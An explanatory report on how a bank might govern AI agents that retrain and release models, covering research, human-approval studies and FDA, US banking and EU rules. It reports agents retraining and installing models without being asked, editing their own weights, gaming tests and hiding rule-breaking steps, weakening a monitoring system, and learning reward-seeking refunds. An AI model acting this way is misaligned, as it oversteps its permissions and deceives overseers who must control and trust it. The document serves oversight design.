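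The study's often-quoted fall in refusals comes from a memory experiment in which the model's weights did not change. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 programming problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that seemed useful. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these notes in its prompt. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat the notes as references and not as rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

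This kind of loss should be easier to reverse than one caused by training, because the notes can be deleted. It is also easier to overlook, because a bank that runs safety tests only when weights change would never test for it. Such a bank would also miss losses caused by changes to the code around a model. When Shao and colleagues let software optimize the steps that another system used to write programs, that system's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure looked harmless because it only made three attempts and combined them into one answer.

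Memory could affect the update agent as well as the model it maintains. In a simulated customer-service test, an agent behaved normally for dozens of rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It soon began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. An update agent that keeps notes on earlier jobs might similarly learn that lowering the pass mark gets candidates accepted. The bank should retest the update agent when its notes change, using past updates for which people already know the right decision.

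## Human approval, and updates made without it

An agent with enough access can replace a model that nobody asked it to change. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes a staged case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026). It ran two copies of one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download and run), both loaded from the same stored weights. One copy powered a coding agent. The other powered an application that turned plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. The application initially scored 0% on test queries.

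Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the request ended, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." It did not mention training or releasing a model. The agent traced the wrong answers to the model, fine-tuned it and installed the new version. The agent ran on the same weights, so the update also replaced the model that would power the agent from then on.

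Irregular planted six invented private details in the training material. The new model could reproduce three of them (an API key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original source. Irregular also found that this kind of update can remove a refusal the model had learned.

The experiment shows that an ordinary repair request can lead an agent to train a new model, but not how often this happens in real deployments. The agent had the code, the weights, the training tools and the ability to release a new model, whereas many companies rent their model from a vendor or require a separate login for releases. The test also used an invented language, which makes training an unusually natural repair. Irregular predicts that agents in real use will find similar workarounds as they improve.

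Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the full update less reliably. The bank shouldn't rely on these failures, since better agents will probably complete more of the updates they start.

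Removing the training tools would not be enough to prevent unapproved updates either. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues switched off the training tools and gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, some of which it changed directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The researchers ask for a person to approve every model made this way. For the bank, the most important permission is write access to the weights that the live service loads.

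### The case for automatic updates

Waiting for human approval also does harm. Suppose scams make up 2% of the bank's 5,000 monthly complaints, and the classifier keeps filing them under "fraud" after the rule has changed. During a two-week wait for approval, it would misfile nearly 50 more scam complaints, some from customers who are running out of time to recover their money.

Human researchers also cost more than agents. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes an August 2026 study in which Claude agents designed and ran training methods to correct faults in other models. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and their best method beat those proposed by experienced researchers. Some developers already leave most decisions about updates to software. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model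 MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes an experiment at the Chinese company MiniMax in which an agent spent over 100 rounds changing code, testing the result and deciding whether to keep it, and scores on internal tests rose by 30%. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran the whole cycle of proposals, training and selection on a 30-billion-parameter model with no human in the loop.

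These were all development jobs, in which a bad round mostly wastes computing time, whereas a bad release at the bank sends customers' complaints to the wrong team.

Supporters of automatic updates can rightly point out that software can undo a release that crashes or makes very large errors faster than a committee can prevent one. But a rollback that depends on the error rate can't start until the labels arrive. If a new model raises the error rate from 8% to 12% and labels take six weeks, the bank will have misfiled about 280 extra complaints by the time a rollback can start.

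The remaining argument for automation is that human approval adds little because people approve by habit. If that is right, waiting for approval delays the bank's model updates with almost no benefit.

### The case for sign-off

The usual argument for human sign-off is accountability. If a bank's model misfiles a scam complaint and the customer loses their savings, someone should be able to explain why the bank released that model, whether or not the law requires oversight. If the approver couldn't understand the evidence, or would have been overruled after refusing, their signature determines who gets blamed but doesn't provide that accountability.

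A better argument for human approval is that tests cover only the harms someone thought to measure. The warning about OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came from experienced staff, not from the tests. The Anthropic study has the same limitation, because the agents' improvements are useful only to the extent that the benchmarks reflect what people want. An approver who reads the new model's answers may notice a fault that no test covers.

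Agents also judge their own work badly or dishonestly. Anthropic monitored 1,601 automated research runs and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*. Some agents gamed the tests and others hid steps that broke the rules. The count excludes any cheating that Anthropic did not detect. In those experiments, people still decided whether the results were good enough.

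This last argument is a stronger case for an independent check than for a human one. A separate test program that the agent cannot alter would catch much of the cheating, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Adding a human reviewer is worth the delay only if that person catches something the program misses.

### How well people review an agent's work

Experiments on human approval have had discouraging results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the company conducting the test replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the test was measuring.

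| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the reviewers would have added only about half a percentage point.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers also had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to make the automated check its default. Even so, the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

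A permission request during a coding session is very different from a decision to replace a bank's classifier, and Anthropic's records suggest that the difference matters. Its users push back far more often when they get a whole plan to consider. They approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, and the figure does not show that they were right. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

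Reviewers can also fall into a habit of approving over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose sharply were also the ones who cut back on comments.

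The agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their work. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They favor habit as the explanation, because reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. That argument isn't quite convincing, since it is also reasonable to check less when the agents write better code. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

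Only 52% of reviewers became more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Most reviews did not end in approval, even in the latest tenth.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates two mechanisms that these studies tend to mix. Automation bias makes reviewers trust an automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Decision fatigue makes them scrutinize repeated requests less and less, until they approve by reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. A bank that asks reviewers for a signature six times a year runs little risk of decision fatigue, but automation bias could affect even the first file they review.

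Sending people more cases can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can be less safe, although most people would call it safer, because each request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

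Reviewers don't always agree on which actions those are. When several people labeled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the bank leaves "is this risky?" to whoever is on duty, the same candidate could pass with one reviewer and fail with another. It's better to agree on the limits before anyone has seen a candidate.

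Approval also depends on what the reviewer is shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a reviewer at the bank who is asked whether to release version 15 can't answer sensibly without seeing which complaints it would file differently.

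The evidence is strongly against asking people to approve each step an update agent takes, but it doesn't rule out asking one person to approve a release a few times a year after reading about its effects. Nobody seems to have tested this for model updates. The case for it rests on the difference between plans and single commands, and on failures like OpenAI's.

### Consent before replacement in MOSS

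A working example of a system that waits for permission is MOSS, which repairs AI agents after release. As Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe it, the system rewrites the code around a language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It tests each repair on copies that are isolated from live users:

1. MOSS collects conversations that went badly, either by scanning recent sessions or because a user complained.
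2. It scores the old agent on these conversations and fixes the scoring criteria for the rest of the job.
3. A coding agent diagnoses the fault, plans a repair and writes the code. Separate review steps can reject the plan or the code.
4. MOSS builds the new version and runs it several times on the conversations that failed.
5. If the results are good enough, it notifies the user and waits. The user can inspect the plan, the changed code and the scores.
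6. Once the user agrees, a supervising program outside the agent installs the new version and checks its health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three successful checks in a row confirm the change. Otherwise the program restores the last version known to work.

Fixing the criteria in step 2 prevents the system from loosening them partway through. The supervising program also looks up the version to restore in its own record, not in the update request, so a faulty request can't make it restore the wrong version.

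The health checks test only whether the program is running and responding, so a version of the bank's classifier that filed every complaint under "account opening" would pass them all within seconds. The agent can also act on the user's behalf to run the command that installs a new version. The bank should require a login that only a person has to run that command.

MOSS is a good model for the order of events, but its published results do not show whether users refuse bad updates, because Cai and colleagues had the software give consent automatically so that the experiment could finish without a person. The average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61, but these were the same tasks MOSS had just been repairing, and only one finished with an average above the pass mark of 0.75.

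### An approval process for the bank

The bank first has to decide which changes need a person's approval. The agent can read records, diagnose faults and train candidates without approval, within a spending limit, because none of this reaches a customer. Anything that changes how the live classifier files complaints needs approval, including a new prompt or an extra rule in the code. Changes to the tests, the pass marks or the 30 complaint types should need a separate approval, which the agent may request but not combine with a release. Restoring the previous version should need no approval.

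Permission to train and permission to release should belong to different accounts. Irregular makes the same point about its experiment, saying that each step was legitimate engineering but nobody had separately authorized the combination. At the bank, the agent's account would be able to save candidate models only to a test area. A release program would install a candidate only if its hash matched the one the approver signed, so it would reject any candidate the agent had altered after approval. A bank that uses the same open-weights model for its classifier and its update agent should also store two copies, so that repairing one never changes the other.

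The reviewer should not be the person who set the tests, because people seldom notice the gaps in a test they designed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit from approval, which rules out an engineer with a release target. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, and between versions of a task with and without AI. At the bank, an approver could maintain the skill that approval depends on by spending an hour each month sorting complaints without seeing the classifier's answers.

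The approver should also be able to change a proposed update, not just accept or refuse it. Amazon's *Bedrock Agents*, one of the examples in the Singapore Consensus, has a mode that lets a person change the details before anything runs. The head of complaints might accept a candidate model for 28 of the 30 complaint types and have people sort the other two.

The agent should not be able to edit the records, and it should not write the summary that the approver reads. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that exploit automation bias by showing reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Agents can also weaken oversight without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system after treating routine coding instructions as permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened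 internal monitoring system*. The bank's test program should therefore fill in the numbers and store them where the agent has no write access. The agent can add a comment, clearly marked as its own.

A limit on releases leaves time to see the effects of each one. If labels take six weeks to arrive, the bank should allow about two releases a quarter. With more, it would install a new version before it knew how the last one had performed, and it could not tell which version had caused a new error. The limit also keeps the number of files low enough for someone to read them properly. It should not apply to rollbacks.

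One named person on each shift should have the authority to order a rollback without asking anyone else. This should not be the person who approved the new model, who may be slow to admit that it was a mistake.

Finally, the bank should check the approver. Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals, but the bank makes too few decisions for that to work well. If one candidate in five deserved refusal, eight good ones in a row would occur 17% of the time, so eight approvals prove very little. Anthropic's experiment suggests a better method. Once or twice a year, the bank could submit a candidate it knows to be bad, with the release program set to ignore any approval, and see whether the approver refuses it.

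### An approval file for the complaint classifier

Suppose the bank has retrained a conventional classifier after moving scam payments from "fraud" to "payments". The file below is a request to the head of complaints to replace version 14 with version 15. "Broken" means that version 14 was right and version 15 is wrong, and "fixed" means the reverse.

| Item | Version 15 | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|
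| Reason for the update | New filing rule from 1 March; memo attached | No dated evidence, or another cause fits as well |
| What changed | Retrained on 120,000 complaints, with old scam complaints relabeled; same 30 types, same use | The purpose or the types have changed without their own review |
| Training labels | 1 wrong in 150 that people relabeled without seeing the existing label | 4 or more wrong |
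| Private details | None in 200 records that a person read after the software scan | Any found |
| Scam payments (200 complaints) | 184 right; version 14 got 6 right | Fewer than 170 right |
| Main test (2,000 complaints) | 100 fixed, 60 broken | Fewer than 93 of these 160 are fixed |
| Types with a legal deadline (1,000 that version 14 got right) | 3 broken | More than 5 broken |
| Each of the 30 types (140 complaints apiece) | Worst is mortgage fees: 4 more broken than fixed | 10 or more on any type |
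| Shadow run (5,000 complaints) | One version right and the other wrong on 350; version 15 right on 220 of them | Fewer than 194 |
| Attempts | Third candidate; all three in the log | Any attempt missing from the log |
| Releases this quarter | 1 | Already 2 |
| Rollback | Rehearsed on 6 May; took 9 minutes | No successful rehearsal in the past 90 days |
| People | Tests: R. Adler. Approval: D. Osei. Rollback: M. Tan | The approver set the tests, trained the model or gains from the release |
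| Changed answers the approver read | All 60 broken cases from the main test; 14 came from relatives with power of attorney, and all 14 went to "account opening" | A pattern that nobody can explain |
| Final test, unseen by the agent | Not yet run | Version 15 does worse than version 14 |
| Decision | Refused, D. Osei, 20 May | |

The limits of 93 and 194 follow the same rule, which is that if two models were equally good, the changed answers would split at least that unevenly less than 5% of the time. The limit for types with a legal deadline would stop about 93% of candidates that break 1% of such cases. The limit for each separate type is looser because the bank tests 30 types.

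A program can enforce every numerical limit in the table, and it should stop any candidate that fails one before the head of complaints reviews it. Nobody should be able to waive a limit for the current candidate, however urgent the release. If a limit turns out to be wrong, the bank can change it for the next candidate.

Version 15 met all of these limits, but the head of complaints refused it because it did badly on complaints from relatives with power of attorney, which the tests did not measure separately. These relatives write about every kind of product, so their complaints were spread thinly across the 30 types and no single type looked bad. Reading 60 complaints takes an hour or two, which is reasonable twice a quarter but impossible 50 times a day.

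The file leaves out the cost of training because the bank has already spent that money. That cost should influence the earlier decision to start training, not the decision to release. The bank runs the final test last, so it can save the test's first use for version 16. Until then, people can sort every complaint that version 14 labels "fraud", so customers who reported scams don't have to wait for the next candidate.

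## What regulators require when a model is changed after release

The bank could adopt this approval process even if no law required it. Legal requirements depend on where a company operates and what its model is for. A US medical-device company may need the government's permission to install a retrained model, while a US bank usually doesn't. In the European Union (EU), the requirements depend heavily on whether the company planned the change in advance.

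| Question | US medical devices | US banks | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes need a new approval? | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorized plan covers them | None under the model-risk guidance; the bank approves its own | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose |
| What can a company settle in advance? | Specific changes, with their methods and pass marks | Whatever its own policy allows | Changes that it documents before release |
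| What must it record? | Each change and the analysis behind it | No fixed list, though the guidance recommends an inventory and documentation | Technical documentation, including changes, and automatic logs |
| Must a person decide on each update? | No | No, though the guidance recommends challenge by independent experts | No, but people must be able to oversee the system in use |

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

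The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices in the United States, including software that uses AI to read scans. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally has to apply again. This is awkward for AI, which may need repeated adjustments that could each require a new application, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

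The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress later wrote it into law for every kind of device. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which dates from August 2025. FDA staff explained the previous edition in detail in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Both editions recommend a plan with three parts:

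1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterward.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

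Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer must check before each update that the description lists the change and that the work followed the protocol's methods and met its pass marks. If the update meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it and record it, with the analysis, in its own quality system. If the update fails either condition, the manufacturer has to work out whether the law requires a new application, and the FDA expects that it usually will.

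The webinar's example is a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model as the protocol describes. Processing becomes 20% faster and accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original, so no application is necessary. Later, the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug, which requires an application because the plan did not include that change.

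Showing that a retrained model is still accurate enough can take hundreds of cases. Suppose the plan requires at least 88% sensitivity, and the retrained model finds 90% of the lesions in a test. With 200 lesions, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 86.5%, so the manufacturer can't yet rule out a true sensitivity below 88%. It would need about 610 lesions for the lower limit to reach 88%.

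The impact assessment also compares each modified version with the device as it was before any planned change. Like the bank's permanent regression set, this stops small losses from adding up over successive updates. Similarly, the FDA requires other products that seek clearance by comparison with the device to use the version from before the planned changes.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers limit a plan to a few specific changes that they can test. These can include improving performance by retraining on new data from the same patient population, accepting the same signal from a new source, and adapting the device to a subgroup of patients for whom data were previously scarce. The device must keep its intended use. For the bank, a similar plan could cover retraining the classifier on newly checked complaints, but not training it to predict which customers will accept a refusal.

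The FDA also recommends that the labeling inform users of the plan and, after each update, describe what changed, how the device now performs and what data the manufacturer used.

The guidance is not law. Its earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes its recommendations as nonbinding. A plan is optional, but a manufacturer without one has to apply for each significant change. Some changes require a new application even with a plan, and the guidance covers these, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

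### Automatic updates under an FDA plan

The FDA does not require a person to approve each update. The plan must state whether the manufacturer will make each change manually or automatically, and whether the change will apply to every device or only locally. FDA staff said in the webinar that automatic changes add complexity, and that clear boundaries on what an update may change would help their review. They strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

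An LLM agent could, in principle, produce an update that needed no new application if it collected the specified data, retrained the model as described and met the pass marks, because neither of the two questions about an update concerns who or what did the work. If the agent diagnosed a fault and devised its own repair, the update would need a new application because the FDA would not have reviewed the method. A manufacturer could list two or three repairs in its plan, each with its own data rules and tests, and let the agent choose among them.

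It is less clear what happens when the manufacturer replaces the agent's own LLM. If the agent's judgement is part of the retraining method that the FDA reviewed, a new LLM may change that method even though the written protocol stays the same. A cautious manufacturer would name the agent's version in the protocol and include a test for replacing it.

### Banks: guidance without an approval step

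US banking regulators have no comparable application process for ordinary models. Their main document on the subject is SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026), which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard since 2011.

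*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, describes SR 11-7 as a response to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on complex models that underestimated how badly markets could fail together. The regulators replaced it, citing 15 years of experience, comments from the industry and advances in modeling. They wanted each bank to match its controls to its own size and risks, and they expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

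The guidance recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. If performance falls outside the bank's limits, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance does not list which changes need a fresh validation (an independent check that the model works and that its limitations are known). The timing of validation depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes.

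Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls. In the scam-payments case, the bank might use a partly tested candidate for scam complaints only, with a caseworker checking each one, until the full tests were complete.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An update agent that reviewed its own candidate would not meet this description. The same text, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends that a bank document, justify and evaluate any adjustments it makes to a vendor's model.

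This guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators write that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So they could not act against the bank merely for lacking a model inventory, but they could if it released classifiers so carelessly that it broke the law on handling complaints.

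### A classifier in scope and an agent out of scope

Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers statistical models and other kinds of AI, but not fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them. The table applies these definitions to the systems discussed so far.

| System | In scope of SR 26-2? | Reason |
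|---|---|---|
| Conventional complaint classifier | Probably | A statistical model that is neither generative nor agentic |
| LLM used as a complaint classifier | Probably not | Generative AI, even if it only picks from 30 types |
| Fixed retraining schedule | No | A deterministic rule |
| UPF, which forecasts future errors | Probably | A statistical method that produces estimates |
| DARE, which learns when to update | Unclear | Its makers call it an agent, but the guidance does not define "agentic" |
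| LLM update agent | No | Generative and agentic AI |

Oddly, a simple regression that recommends a retraining date is probably in scope, while an LLM that chooses the date, the data and the type of repair is not. The bank could also take its classifier's job out of scope by giving it to an LLM, even if the LLM made more mistakes.

Although the guidance leaves the agent out of scope, it still covers any new version of the conventional classifier that the agent retrains. A validator can examine the training data, the tests and the errors no matter who produced them. But that review covers one candidate at a time, so it would not normally show that the agent blames the wrong cause in one case out of five, or that it tends to give up on rare complaint types. To detect such patterns, a bank would have to test the agent separately, for example by replaying past decisions.

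How closely a bank should monitor even the classifier depends on the model's importance. The guidance allows light monitoring of models that a bank considers immaterial, but the regulators generally regard models that help a bank meet legal requirements as riskier. The bank therefore has a good reason to treat its letter-sorting classifier as important if a misfiled complaint can cause it to miss a legal deadline.

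### Objections to the exclusion

The American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for LLMs and was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the regulators removed it without supplying another framework. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, but several agents may now pass work to one another, and an early mistake can spread through all of them. The article asks whether a bank could name the person responsible for each agent without looking it up.

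The article also argues that "not enforceable" may mean little in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the regulators called it guidance. The article predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents. A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still manage the risks the guidance leaves out. The footnote supports that reading because it leaves banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their existing risk management.

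In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that AI came up in every bank examination, according to one source, and that examiners were asking about human oversight and "kill switches". By October, the questions were more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that regulators wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves their actions, whether banks can audit their decisions and how to shut them down.

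In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators also promised in April to issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but this was still only planned in June. The FDIC has made a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. In it, the agency mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can tell careless adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

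### The OCC's framework for agents

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers ordinary commercial AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence" following an executive order. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework as the first specific to AI from a federal bank regulator.

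The framework sets no new requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of a failure, however simple or advanced the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

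This reasoning applies well to an update agent because its risk depends largely on its permissions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that giving an agent more authority can change its risk even when the underlying model stays the same. If the bank lets an agent install updates that it previously only recommended, the bank should therefore reassess the agent, even though its code hasn't changed.

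The framework sorts uses into four tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances, and Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of Tier 2. The bank's update agent is very unlikely to belong in Tier 4, because it reads customers' complaints. If it also installed new classifiers on its own, it would move toward Tier 1, though misfiling a complaint is usually less serious than wrongly refusing a loan. The framework has no compulsory formula, so two examiners could reasonably disagree about the agent's tier.

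Several of the OCC's suggestions apply to model updates. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is for and what it may do, both before release and after a material change. Mayer Brown adds that a bank may treat any activity outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Under this approach, the bank would investigate an unrequested update like the one in Irregular's experiment, even if the new model worked perfectly.

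The OCC also recognises that a single validation before release may not be enough for a system that changes often or gives different answers to the same question. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) advises banks to test such systems again after vendor updates. If a bank's update agent uses a vendor's LLM, the vendor could change the agent's decisions without warning, so the contract should require advance notice.

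The framework distinguishes between having a person approve an action before it happens and having a person monitor the agent with the practical ability to intervene. The bank chooses between them based on factors such as how serious and how reversible the action is. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to refuse, and that a nominal click of approval is not necessarily meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig notes that large numbers of approvals may weaken oversight, which matches the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

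A bank should keep enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and have a way to suspend the agent and reverse any harm, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026).

The framework is for the OCC's own examiners, so a bank supervised by another federal regulator cannot assume the same approach applies. State supervisors published a separate framework in September 2026, according to Steptoe. The OCC's framework is itself an example of human sign-off, since the OCC discloses that it wrote the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

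### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. Sorting complaints is not on the list, so the rules below probably don't apply to the bank's classifier, but they would apply to a model that scores its loan applicants.

Before release, the system's provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

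Under the EU AI Act, a later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation.

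Suppose the bank documents that it will retrain its loan model every quarter on newly repaid and defaulted loans, using the same inputs and staying within fixed limits on accuracy and on differences between groups. An agent could then retrain the model this way without triggering a new assessment. If the agent instead added customers' shopping records as an input, and the model became less accurate for some groups, the change would probably be substantial.

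This resembles an FDA plan, except that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorizing it, while a bank that provides its own credit model both writes and assesses the plan. The bank may therefore be tempted to write a plan broad enough to cover anything an agent might do. The Act requires a detailed description of planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant, so a sentence such as "the agent will improve the model when necessary" would probably not be enough.

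For systems that keep learning, Article 15 requires providers to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Credit scoring carries this risk. A bank learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them, so people whom the model wrongly refuses never appear in the data as good customers. An agent that retrained the model on repayment records alone would perpetuate these mistakes. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and record whether they repay.

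The Act's rules on human oversight concern the system in use. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its answers and stop it. A bank could comply by giving trained staff the power to override loan decisions. The article does not require these staff to approve each retrained version.

Providers must keep technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes over the system's life, for ten years. High-risk systems must also automatically log events, including those that help identify a substantial modification. An update agent could supply much of this material, though the same caution about letting an agent edit its own records applies.

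### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider

A company that buys a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the duties, if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. The same applies if the company changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. If the bank's agent adapted the complaint classifier to help decide who gets a loan, the bank would take on these duties, perhaps without anyone noticing the change. The earlier advice to review the intended use after any update that changes what a model does would therefore matter legally.

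Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as LLMs that can do many different tasks. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. The indicative threshold is training with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than this threshold. Suppose the original developer trained an LLM on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about five trillion. If the bank fine-tunes all the weights on 120,000 complaints of 300 tokens each, going through them three times, it uses 108 million tokens, or about one 46,000th of the threshold. An agent could repeat this training every day for a century without reaching the threshold. A company that did pass it would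 have duties only for its own modification.

A small update can still count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because the test depends on the update's effects rather than on how much computing it takes. For example, training a credit model on a few hundred badly chosen examples takes very little computing but could make the model unfair.

### Dates and objections in the EU

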